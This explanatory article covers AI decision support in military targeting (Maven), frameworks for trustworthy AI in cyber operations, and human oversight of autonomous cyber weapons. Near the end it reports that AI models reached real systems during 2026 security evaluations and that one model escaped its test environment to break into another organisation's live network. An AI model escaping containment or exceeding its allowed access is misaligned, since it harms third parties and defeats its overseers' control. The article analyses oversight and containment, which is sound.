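# Human-machine teams in military operations: reliability, explanation and oversight of AI in warfighting

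## What is a human-machine team in a military operation?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that divide the work of a military task between them. The AI system may pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets or draft a plan of attack. It may also flag an intruder and propose a response in a military cyber operation, which uses software or network access to achieve a military goal against an adversary or to defend one's own systems. People decide what to do with the AI system's output and keep the authority to use force.

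Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues (2019), in *AI Enabling Technologies*, a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reserve "teaming" for tasks on which the human and the machine depend on each other. They use "collaboration" more broadly, to include work that one side finishes and hands over to the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, explain this interdependence with a guide dog. A blind person needs the dog to find the way, and accepting its help creates a new need to control where it goes. Similarly, an analyst who hands her video feeds to a detection algorithm no longer has to watch every feed, but she now needs a way to direct the algorithm and notice when it is wrong.

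Most of the machines in these teams are decision-support systems, which gather data and propose targets, priorities or plans for a person to accept or reject. They do more than a simple tool such as a rifle scope, which proposes nothing, and less than an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. The word "team" is partly an aspiration, since Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, describe the US military's goal as machines that serve as partners to their operators but judged the systems of that time to be still largely tools. They also report that the Pentagon's AI ethics principles hold humans responsible for what these systems do, so calling a machine a teammate does not shift blame to it.

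### The Maven Smart System

The running example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted platform for targeting and planning, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to run computer vision (software that learns from labelled images to recognise objects) on footage from drones and other aircraft. The motive was that people watching surveillance video "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things", as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a March 2026 demonstration covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

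According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the present system merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one shared map of the battlefield. Stanley compared it with the eight or nine separate systems that commanders previously had to consult. Computer vision marks objects on the map. On the same screen, users can switch layers of data on and off, turn a detection into a task, and compare courses of action, which are proposed plans for carrying out the task.

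In late 2024 the platform gained Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (an AI system trained on text that can summarise documents and answer requests in ordinary language). Klare reports that commanders could use it to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. The US military has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it. The machine in a team can therefore change for reasons unrelated to its performance, and users then have to learn how the new one works.

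On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September. The status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, a defence analyst, called it "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers across all the services.) Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, said the services do not organise training and maintenance for a system until it has that status. Maven's use had already spread, but its users had lacked formal training for that reason, she said.

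Maven's user base had grown to more than 100,000 personnel by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so a good share of those users may never work with targets.

### One target, from first sighting to damage report

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar, mounted on a truck, is hidden near a town. Armed forces divide the process of attacking it in different ways, but a simple version has six steps: finding, identifying, nominating, approving, striking and assessing.

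Software carries out most of the finding step. It compares radar emissions, images and intercepted communications, and marks the map where they suggest a vehicle of interest. People decide beforehand where the drones fly and what kinds of object the software should look for, which limits what it can find.

To identify the truck, the software attaches a label to the mark, such as "mobile radar". A person then has to judge whether the label is right and whether the thing is a lawful target. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. In Stanley's demonstration, the user's part looked small on screen. After a "left click, right click, left click", the object became a detection and moved into a workflow. An outside observer cannot see what checking, if any, accompanies those clicks.

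The next step is nomination, in which a person or machine proposes a target that nobody has yet approved for attack. The machine can list the radar with missile batteries, communications nodes and senior commanders, and rank them. The person sets the criteria and can remove items. Nomination gets less attention than the approval that follows. It perhaps deserves more, because an officer given a list of forty targets will tend to start at the top.

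Before approval, the software works out which friendly unit is best placed to attack, and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. The approving officer weighs the military value of the radar against the danger to people in the town, then chooses a plan, amends it or refuses approval. Officers are supposed to review every target this way before anyone issues a strike order.

A crew or a missile battery carries out the strike, and the software passes the plan to them. A former senior defence official, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop, said that producing targets for humans to review is fundamentally different from "doing targeting off of" the platform as a means of command. The official thought that Maven's new status could in theory make the latter possible.

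Assessment is the last step of the cycle and leads into the next one. Klare writes that the system can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. People have to decide whether the reports are right, whether the radar needs a second strike, and whether anyone was hurt who should not have been. Mistakes at this step carry over into the next cycle, so if a report wrongly lists the radar as intact, the wrecked truck goes back on the target list.

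### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels dominate public discussion of how people and machines divide control. As Gadepally and colleagues define them, a human *in* the loop works closely with the machine and contributes at least as much as it does. A human *on* the loop mainly supervises, while automated techniques do most of the work and pass important items to the human. A human *out of* the loop takes no part under normal conditions. In debates about weapons, the labels usually refer more narrowly to control over individual attacks. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop can veto one, and a person out of the loop can do neither.

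An officer using Maven could be described as either in the loop or on the loop. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, that Maven "keeps a human in the loop". That is correct in the narrower sense, since a person approves the strike. But Maven also sifts large amounts of data and passes the important items to a human, which is very nearly the Lincoln Laboratory description of a human *on* the loop.

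More importantly, the labels record where a person sits in the process but not what determines whether her presence matters. Two officers who approve targets are both in the loop even if one has an hour, the original images and a lawyer in the room, while the other has a ranked list, a few seconds for each item and no access to the underlying data. Brian Hudson argues in an opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), that someone in the second position "is not exercising meaningful independent judgment". He adds that software can shape an attack without firing a weapon, because it affects what looks urgent and which facts never reach the screen.

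Manson's reporting suggests that the second officer has a real counterpart. One officer told her of agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is one person's recollection, and it does not establish that the conclusions were wrong or that the officer had no grounds for accepting them. Rapid agreement might be sensible if the system is very good, but it could also reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The label "in the loop" does not distinguish between the two.

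### Four properties worth keeping apart

If the labels are too coarse, a more specific description has to replace them and cover four properties. Two belong to the machine, one to the interaction between machine and person, and one to the people and organisation around them.

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. The last three words carry most of the weight. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. Investigators found, as Konaev and colleagues recount, that the software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but did poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking a bicycle across the road. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this. (Maven's own figures come later, with the evidence on reliability.)

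Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do, including in conditions it has not met before. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving in a convoy of partly uncrewed trucks, who needs to know what the vehicles will do if they meet an obstacle. Predictability and reliability do not always go together. A truck that always stops at puddles is predictable but not very useful. A truck that picks the right route nineteen times in twenty, but otherwise does something nobody expected, may be harder to work with than its success rate suggests.

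An explanation is information about why a system gave a particular output, in a form its recipient can use. For the truck-mounted radar, it might be a note that the label is based on a signal at a certain frequency and the vehicle's shape in an image from that morning. An explanation need not fully describe the computation. Gadepally and colleagues distinguish interpretable systems, whose actual process a human can follow, from those that are merely explainable. A decision tree, which goes through a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, is both. A neural network is ordinarily neither, though engineers can train a decision tree to imitate it and then read the tree. The tree gives only an approximate account of the network, which a reader might mistake for an exact one.

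Oversight is the ability and authority of people to understand, check, correct and stop a system. An officer exercises it when she notices that the file on a building is ten years old, orders a new image and takes the building off the target list. She has the ability only if she can see the file's date, and the authority only if her superiors accept the delay. Oversight is part of what lawyers and diplomats call meaningful human control, which also requires that the person have time to judge and be answerable for the outcome.

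### What teamwork requires

A reliable machine could still be a poor partner. Matthew Johnson, a researcher at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, and his colleagues name three further requirements. Observability means that each party shows the other the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task. Predictability means that each acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

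All three requirements apply in both directions between people and machines. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, point out that machines are not particularly good at observing the status of the people they work with. An algorithm that sends nominations to a tired officer at the same rate as to a fresh one fails on observability, even if its own display is clear. Designers should aim for enough of each requirement to support the work at hand, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

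Gadepally and colleagues summarise Johnson's finding that collaboration needs "MORE attention" as a system becomes more autonomous. A remote-controlled robot rarely surprises its operator, because she has made all its choices. A robot that makes its own choices saves the operator work, but she has to anticipate what it will do.

The finding comes from a small experiment reported in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012). In a computer game, 24 students at Delft University of Technology each worked with a software agent to fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The student and the agent could not see each other, and the agent never made a mistake at its own task. Each student played at four levels of agent autonomy, from the lowest, where the student ordered every movement, to the highest, where the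 student only told the agent to achieve the goal.

As the agent's autonomy rose, the students found it less of a burden but harder to follow, and both trends were statistically significant. At the highest level, the agent got in the student's way at doorways far more often than at any other level, and the two players wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour. Sixty-three percent of the students thought the team did best at the second-highest level, where the student still chose which colour to pursue, while only 17 percent chose full autonomy.

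The evidence that autonomy made the teams slower is much weaker. Average completion times improved and then worsened as autonomy increased, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). With four levels of autonomy, chance alone would make the most autonomous agent miss the fastest run for 75 percent of the students, and the observed figure was 83 percent. By design, the teams also had no support for coordination beyond a message that a task was complete. The study therefore supports the claim that autonomy without such support makes a partner harder to follow. It does not measure how much the support would help, and its task of fetching blocks is very different from choosing targets.

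Experience elsewhere loosely fits this pattern. Johnson and Vera note that more advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training than earlier ones, and that the US Defense Department's investments in autonomy have raised its operating costs when planners had expected savings.

### Why armed forces want these teams

The first military argument for human-machine teams is speed. A mobile radar that is beside a town at noon may be gone by one o'clock. According to DefenseScoop, Maven can cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from hours to minutes or less. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the 2026 war on Iran, said that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The officers Klare describes also value speed because an enemy under continuous attack has little chance to rebuild.

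Drones and satellites also produce more footage than any staff can watch. Machines analyse it imperfectly, but without them it would often go unwatched and protect nobody. Critics of these systems do not always take this into account.

Teaming can also keep soldiers out of danger. Konaev and colleagues report that researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, estimated that a supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and uncrewed vehicles behind it would expose 37 percent fewer soldiers than current practice. The US Air Force has pursued a similar idea with its Skyborg programme, in which cheap drones would fly ahead of crewed fighters and take the greater risks.

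The claim that human-machine teams make fewer mistakes is the most attractive part of the case for them and the hardest to test. Some evidence supports it. Kraus, citing Manson's book, describes a live US raid in which a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Other arguments are counterfactual. A US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, and a member of the Maven team maintained that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another said that an algorithm would never have taken the shot in a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011. Both men may be right, but they had worked on Maven, and neither claim can be checked.

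A Google engineer who opposed her company's part in Maven complained that people always promise the technology will save lives without saying how. Kraus thinks this complaint goes too far, because software that spots a civilian in time can clearly save one. But he thinks the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because more efficient targeting may tempt commanders to order more strikes. For example, a team that halved its error rate per strike but carried out three times as many strikes would make 50% more mistakes.

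## What does the case for trustworthy AI in military cyber operations say?

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Based Military Cyber Operations* (2024), Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands proposes a definition and a design framework for trustworthy AI in cyber warfare. She found plenty of general guidance on trustworthy AI but little that dealt with military or cyber operations, and to her knowledge nobody had defined the term for this field before. She notes that AI can help armed forces identify targets, estimate side effects and respond to intruders, but also brings legal, social and ethical risks. Engineers cannot remove those risks at the end of a project, so the people who commission, build and use the systems have to deal with them at every stage and need a shared account of what that involves.

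### Why cyber operations need their own account

Cyber operations happen largely in software, so parts of them are comparatively easy to hand to AI. *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2026) points out that AI in this field avoids many of the sensing and movement problems of physical military systems.

The effects are harder to contain because military and civilian users often share networks, and malware aimed at the wrong target could spread far beyond it within seconds. Attackers hide their identities, and a network can change between the planning and the start of an operation. States also keep cyber operations secret, which leaves researchers with little data on past incidents, as Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) observe in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*. An adversary can also attack the AI itself,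 and tampering with its training data might lead it to the wrong target.

Two of these reasons, uncertainty and shared infrastructure, also complicate air strikes, so they do not set cyber operations apart. The scarcity of data and the AI's own exposure to attack are stronger reasons, because both undermine the usual way of building confidence in software, which is to test it on many realistic examples. Even so, most of the framework would suit a drone or a targeting platform equally well. Maathuis's later papers apply much of the same thinking to military operations in general.

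### The definition and its three dimensions

Maathuis defines trustworthy AI in military cyber operations as a sub-field of AI that aims to embed "legal, social, and ethical norms, principles, and values" in AI systems, from design to use, when armed forces conduct cyber operations or build cyber weapons. Her examples of cyber operations include Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the attacks on Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine from 2015.

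Defining trustworthiness as a field of study is slightly odd, because the definition doesn't help a commander decide whether a particular tool deserves trust. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines, on which she draws, are more direct. They require AI to respect rights, regulations and core values, and to be technically robust and reliable. She also cites a useful distinction between actual and perceived trustworthiness, since a polished display can make software seem more trustworthy without making it less likely to be wrong.

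The framework turns the definition into three dimensions: functions, phases and context. Functions are the requirements to build into the AI system. Phases are the system's design, development, evaluation and use. Context covers the operation, its stakeholders and the relations between them, including flows of information and conflicts of interest.

The functions fall into three groups. The first is legal norms, which include international humanitarian law, criminal law, the domestic law of the countries involved and the rules of engagement, which set out when and how forces may act in a given operation. The second is "social principles", which are published standards and guidelines from bodies such as the European Commission, the engineering association IEEE and defence organisations. The third is ethical values. She lists eight but pairs security with privacy when she assigns technical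 measures, so there are seven measures. The last column shows the choice each measure leaves to the people running the project.

| Value | Measure | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explanation methods that suit their recipients and take account of the trade-off with accuracy | How much accuracy to give up for a clearer explanation |
| Responsibility | Mechanisms that cover both what the system is allowed to do and what is right to do | Who rules on an attack that is lawful but seems wrong |
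| Security and privacy | Risk assessments and protection against attack, for people as well as data and software | Which weaknesses are serious enough to halt the project |
| Robustness | Reliable performance when data or surroundings change | How much change the system must withstand |
| Autonomy | A level of independence that respects the law and preserves human oversight | Which actions need a person's approval |
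| Fairness | Safeguards against bias and unequal treatment, from design to deployment | Whose treatment to compare |
| Non-maleficence | Limits on harm and damage, whether intentional or negligent | How much harm is too much |

Fairness has no obvious meaning for malware. One sensible reading is that software that estimates civilian harm should not give lower figures for a district merely because the software has less data about the people there.

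Engineers also cannot copy the legal norms into a specification, because the norms are still being worked out. Scholars from American and Dutch military academies met in November 2025 to examine whether and how AI changes the application of international law to cyber operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026).

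### One piece of malware through four phases

Maathuis's example is a joint operation in wartime, in which the attacking force uses malware with AI to degrade the enemy's lines of communication. She describes the case in a few sentences, so the other details have to come from her companion papers and, in places, from imagining what a project team would need to decide.

In the **design phase**, the team works out what the legal norms, social principles and ethical values mean for this weapon, and plans how to prevent unintended effects. Suppose the enemy's headquarters shares a network with a hospital. Planners must decide which communications are a lawful target, how long the disruption should last and which civilian services must keep working. Maathuis describes a similar case in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025). If hospitals or utilities share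 the network, the attack may be disproportionate, meaning its expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attack may be proportionate if the targeted server is well isolated and the military gain is high.

Planners also have to decide what counts as harm. *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) applies expert rules to 54 combinations of civilian injury, civilian death, damage to civilian objects and military advantage. The rules classify 34 combinations as proportionate if only physical harm counts, and 30 if psychological harm counts too. Software testing cannot show which figure is right, because the choice of which harms to count is a value judgement.

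In the **development phase**, engineers turn these decisions into code. Maathuis suggests LIME and SHAP, two methods for estimating which inputs most influenced an AI system's output, and calls for mechanisms that avoid or limit collateral effects. Her earlier paper, *On the Road to Designing Responsible AI Systems in Military Cyber Operations* (2022), describes such mechanisms more specifically. Engineers can program duties to limit civilian harm and let the system engage a target only if stated conditions hold. In the hospital case, the malware might have to stay inactive unless it can confirm that it has reached the military part of the network.

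In the **evaluation phase**, the team should test the system in realistic settings, using military, legal, technical and ethical measures of success. The team could build a copy of the shared network, including hospital traffic, and see what the malware does when its map of the network is out of date. Evaluators should also test the explanations. *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2022) proposes that an explanation should be sufficient, faithful to what the system did, and clear and useful to its recipients. It should also improve their understanding without slowing the system down. An officer might want to know why the software judged the attack proportionate, and when it is likely to fail. If the system fails a test, the engineers go back to the relevant step and change it.

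In the **use phase**, operators monitor performance and compliance in real time and record the effects on the target and on bystanders. They would have to watch the hospital's connection as closely as the headquarters'. This may be difficult because a weapon that cuts communications can also cut the signals operators use to monitor it. The team needs to decide in advance what the malware should do if it loses contact. Maathuis calls ongoing monitoring crucial but does not discuss this problem.

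These are the phases of a software project, and they do not correspond to those of the military targeting cycle. Maathuis and colleagues describe six phases in that cycle. The commander sets objectives in the first and assesses proportionality in the third, when staff match targets with weapons. By then the engineers may have finished the AI system, in which case the commander can refuse to use it but cannot easily change its definition of harm.

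### People before, in and over the loop

That difference in timing may be why Maathuis places stakeholders before, in and over the loop. She does not define the three positions. A natural reading is that people *before* the loop set the system's purpose, build it and test it, people *in* the loop make or approve decisions during the operation, and people *over* the loop supervise and can intervene. The first group is the useful addition, because the usual labels (in, on and out of the loop) describe only what people do once the machine is running, after its designers have already made many decisions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly describes meaningful human control as a relation between humans, technology and context, which nobody can establish by inspecting the technology alone.

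Engineers have the most demanding role in this scheme. They build, deploy, evaluate and upgrade the system, and certify it where necessary, in line with legal and ethical norms. In practice, they must turn a word like "excessive" into something a program can apply. Few engineers could do that without a lawyer's help, so the 2022 paper on responsible AI includes military lawyers and ethicists among the people who take part in design.

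Commanders remain responsible for targeting decisions. Maathuis writes, following earlier work, that they should answer for massive civilian damage if they knew or should have known that the weapon would cause it. Under that standard, a commander who never learned how an AI weapon behaves has a poor excuse. She recommends training with games and simulations. She also warns that trusting the AI too much exposes commanders to behaviour they did not expect, while trusting it too little may lead them to impose very strict controls that still fail to prevent such behaviour.

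In *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations* (2024), Maathuis argues that designers should put human needs, reasoning, input, control and feedback at the centre. She surrounds these with a technical layer (requirements, data, the AI model), a socio-technical layer (norms and values) and a social layer (the background and conditions of the operation). Ideally, she writes, a system combines a high level of human control with a high level of automation. A system can have both, but this is not guaranteed. In the block-fetching experiment by Johnson and colleagues, students found their software partner harder to follow as its autonomy increased.

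Civilians have the weakest position. They count as stakeholders because the operation may harm them, but they don't build or approve anything, and secrecy prevents anyone from consulting them. For the evaluation phase, Maathuis asks for the views of "directly involved stakeholders", which would hardly include the hospital's patients. Somebody would have to speak for them, perhaps a legal adviser or an engineer who knows what hospitals use their networks for, but the framework doesn't assign anyone this job.

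### From the system to the team

The framework is mainly about making an AI system trustworthy. In *Trustworthy Human-Autonomy Teaming for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2024), Maathuis also proposed a definition and a design framework, this time for the team that assesses whether an attack is proportionate. Maathuis and Cools later built a simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025). They criticize researchers for often treating a human-machine team as one collective agent and so missing the interactions between its members.

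Their model has four dimensions:

- Adjustable autonomy changes how much the AI may do as the mission and its uncertainties change.
- Multi-layered control provides continuous monitoring and accountability.
- Bidirectional feedback lets the person and the AI exchange reasons, doubts and lessons.
- Collaborative decision-making attaches a confidence level and a rationale to each proposal.

Maathuis and Cools model how these dimensions interact using system dynamics, a method for simulating quantities that rise and fall and affect one another. They track six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust in the AI, the AI's authority and the person's mental workload. The person learns from the AI's feedback, but workload slows this learning. The AI learns from the person's feedback and loses competence as its environment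 changes.

Five feedback loops connect the quantities, and two amplify change. Better explanations speed up learning, and an AI that exceeds expectations gains authority and data, which may improve its performance further. The other three loops dampen change. Rising uncertainty reduces the AI's authority, greater authority brings more supervision, and overloading the person both reduces the AI's authority and slows the flow of tasks. The last loop seems easier to apply in a planning office than in a battle, where the enemy partly determines how fast tasks arrive.

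The equation for authority shows how the model works. If *U* is the AI's authority, *T* is trust, *S* is shared awareness and *σ* is uncertainty in the environment, then

rate of change of *U* = 0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*

with the weights that Maathuis and Cools chose for their test case. In this hypothetical operation, a cyber attack disables the command servers of an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour, so that crewed aircraft can get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt control of shipping. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25, authority at 0.20 and uncertainty at 0.35.

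For the first half hour of the simulation, the person and the AI learn from each other, the AI is cautiously given more authority, and the proportionality score stays slightly above zero. Then trust collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44 percent of the hour. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the attack fails the legal test and that the commander should delay, abort or re-plan it.

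The caution is welcome, but the reasoning behind it is doubtful. International humanitarian law does not ask for what share of an hour an attack would be proportionate. More seriously, military advantage in the model depends partly on the AI's authority, so taking authority away from the AI makes the attack look less valuable. Disabling an air-defence network is worth the same whoever does the planning. (A slower team might miss its opportunity, but that would call for a delay in the model, which is a different thing.)

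Uncertainty also looks like too weak a brake on the AI's authority. Maathuis and Cools state that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. At the starting values, trust and shared awareness add about 0.27 to the rate at which authority changes, and uncertainty subtracts about 0.09. If uncertainty jumped to 1, presumably the top of the scale, it would subtract 0.25, and the AI would still gain authority. The workload brake might prevent this, but the equation by itself does not enforce the stated policy. Nobody could have found this problem in a purely verbal framework, which is a good reason to write mathematical models.

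Some evidence also goes against the assumption that mutual learning makes a team better. Maathuis and Cools cite an urban search and rescue experiment in which structured co-learning helped people understand their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. A later paper, *Responsible Human-AI Teaming in Military Operations Model* (2026), adds an ontology, a formal vocabulary for describing the members of such a team and how they interact. The ontology would help designers specify a team, but it would not show that the team works.

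### How well does the argument hold up?

Maathuis derived the 2024 framework from a literature review and a design method and illustrated it with an invented scenario, but she did not test it on a real project or exercise. The 2020 decision-support model, which she and colleagues built using interviews and focus groups, is perhaps the closest her work comes to an outside test. Four technical and military experts assessed it on two cases. Such a panel can catch an absurd result, but it cannot show that commanders would make better decisions with the model.

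Her more recent evaluations are larger but provide less evidence about the real world. In the agent-based model of 2025, 1,000 simulated agents assessed attacks and found 630 of them, or 63 percent, proportionate. The expert rules also class 63 percent of combinations as proportionate (34 of 54), so the simulation seems to have reproduced the ratio already in the rules. In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), Maathuis trained software by trial and error, adding 10 points for each answer that matched the experts' rule and subtracting 10 for each that did not. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the same 54 cases it had trained on. This shows that the software can memorise a table, but the difficult part of a real assessment is deciding which row applies. She leaves uncertainty and incomplete information to future work. The table itself is also not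 quite stable, since with psychological harm included it has 32 proportionate cases in this paper and 30 in the other 2026 paper.

A second weakness is that the framework does not rank conflicting values. Suppose engineers can choose between two models for recognising the enemy's part of the shared network. One is 95% accurate but provides no intelligible explanation for its outputs, while the other provides explanations but is only 90% accurate. Maathuis tells the engineers to consider the trade-off, but they would probably do that without the framework. Transparency can also conflict with security, since an enemy could exploit a full account of how malware selects its targets. In the 2022 paper on responsible AI, under the heading "The Tragedy of Metrics", she argues that developers need social and ethical metrics as well as technical ones. She does not supply any or say how to weigh them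 against the technical ones.

The third weakness is the lack of thresholds. The agent-based model comes closest to having them. It treats an attack as proportionate if its military advantage is at least *α* times the expected collateral damage, and disproportionate if the damage is more than *β* times the advantage. Maathuis doesn't give *α* or *β* a value, and the model is consistent only if *β* = 1/*α*. For example, an attack with equal damage and advantage would be neither proportionate nor disproportionate if *α* and *β* were both 2, and would be both if they were both one half.

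The best reply to the last two objections is that a framework is a checklist that planners have to fill in for each operation. The law has no numerical threshold either. Maathuis and colleagues report that different military legal advisers have taken "excessive" to mean a "significant imbalance", something "clearly unreasonable" or a "shock to the conscience". A threshold that suited an attack on an isolated server could be badly wrong for a network with a hospital on it, and a commander might defer to it simply because it was a number. Maathuis also presents the framework as a foundation, to be developed further and applied to different types of operation in future work.

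This reply deals fairly well with the missing thresholds. It is less convincing on conflicts between values, because planners who have filled in every line may still disagree about which line should take priority. A pilot's checklist works partly because certain answers keep the aircraft on the ground. Maathuis does not say which answers should rule out using the malware, or who would have the authority to enforce that. Planners could add both for each operation, but they would also have to show that the checklist changes what people notice. A small trial would be enough to start with. It would give several planning teams the same shared network, give half of them the framework, and count how many teams in each half find the hospital.

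## What happens to human oversight when cyber operations run at machine speed?

In a cyber operation that largely runs itself, people have to make most of their decisions before launch, because the software may take its next step before anyone has read about the last one. An officer overseeing an air strike, by contrast, can look at one target and approve one attack. Cyber planners have to limit what the software may touch, what it may do there and how long it may run, and specify what must make it stop. If they find a hospital on the enemy's network, for example, those limits have to keep the malware away from it after launch.

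### Why nobody can approve every step

*Bridging the Gap* (Malek and Nelwan, 2025) cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recognises that a cyber incident can grow into a crisis within milliseconds. A person needs longer than that just to notice an alert.

Many operations are slower, though. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a laboratory test by the defence contractor Booz Allen in which AI models needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of an unfamiliar network to the industrial control network inside. Other operations take most of a day, which would give an officer time to approve some of the steps. The difficulty is that there are very many steps, each small and technical. A request to log in to a server looks much the same whether the server belongs to a headquarters or a hospital.

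The officer may not know which it is, either. The Dutch officers and scholars Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers point out in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that targets in cyberspace are often servers or network addresses with no clear link to the people who use them. Malek and Nelwan, of the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, add that civilians own nearly all the infrastructure outside the military's own networks. An attacker who doesn't know how those systems depend on one another may harm civilians by accident.

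Malware can also spread, and even malware that doesn't spread can shut down a service that other systems need. The harm may build up slowly, or something may stop working without any physical damage. If an attack cuts the link between a hospital and its laboratory, doctors may get test results hours late, but a drone overhead couldn't photograph that harm. Harm that is hard to observe weakens the assessment step of the targeting cycle.

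### What could a person have foreseen about NotPetya?

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 used malware that spread automatically, without AI. The attackers, whom US prosecutors later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, hid the malware in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It copied itself across company networks and scrambled data beyond recovery. Ukraine was the main victim, but the malware also travelled along private connections between offices and business partners. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at $200 million to $300 million. Hospitals in Pennsylvania lost access to patient histories and laboratory records. The malware even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

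Anyone planning this operation could have foreseen much of that. Companies all over Ukraine used M.E.Doc to file their taxes, so most of the victims would be civilian and some would have offices abroad. The malware spread by itself and did not distinguish military computers from others. Six weeks earlier, the WannaCry malware had spread around the world within a day by exploiting one of the same software flaws.

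The planners in Moscow could not have foreseen which companies would suffer most, because that depended on how each had connected its offices and whether it had installed certain updates. But they could have seen that the design put hospitals at risk without knowing that one in Pennsylvania would be hit. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". It is not publicly known whether the attackers misjudged the spread or didn't care, and better foresight would have helped only if they had misjudged it.

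### Limits set before launch

Planners can still restrict a cyber weapon when they cannot predict whom it will harm. Suppose the malware for the shared network has to cut the headquarters' communications for two hours.

Operators could limit the software's targets with a list of specific machines or with a description, such as "servers that carry military messages". The list is safer at first, but the enemy may later reassign a machine on it. The description can keep up with such changes, but the software then has to recognise a military server without a person checking its answer.

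A limit on effects reduces the harm from mistakes. If malware hits the wrong server, interrupting its traffic does less lasting harm than erasing the server. A limit on duration has to work even if the operators lose contact, so the malware should stop after two hours by its own clock. Planners also need conditions for stopping early, such as finding medical records or a machine that is missing from the network map. Very strict conditions may make the weapon useless, because hardly any real network matches its map exactly. The commander has to decide before launch how much of that risk to accept.

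Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran, had limits of this kind. Its code included a date after which it would stop spreading, and it began sabotage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. The security firm Symantec counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, presumably far more than the attackers wanted. Once the malware had spread too far, the restriction on where it could begin sabotage was the main limit on the damage.

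AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, make such limits harder to enforce. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Some of the boundaries failed even though the evaluators had good reasons to keep the tests contained, so a military planner should not assume that an agent will stay inside a boundary just because its instructions mention one.

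Something outside the agent should also enforce the boundary. In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to run agents in isolated environments, control their access tightly and keep people overseeing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC also told organisations to work out first how much autonomy an agent needs.

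This advice suits an agent on its owner's network better than one on the enemy's, where the attacker doesn't control the systems that would contain it. An attacking force could keep the agent on its own servers and pass each command through a filter. That would preserve a way to stop the agent, but the operation would need a live connection throughout. Malware that has to work alone inside the enemy's network must have all its limits built in.

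### Defending a network

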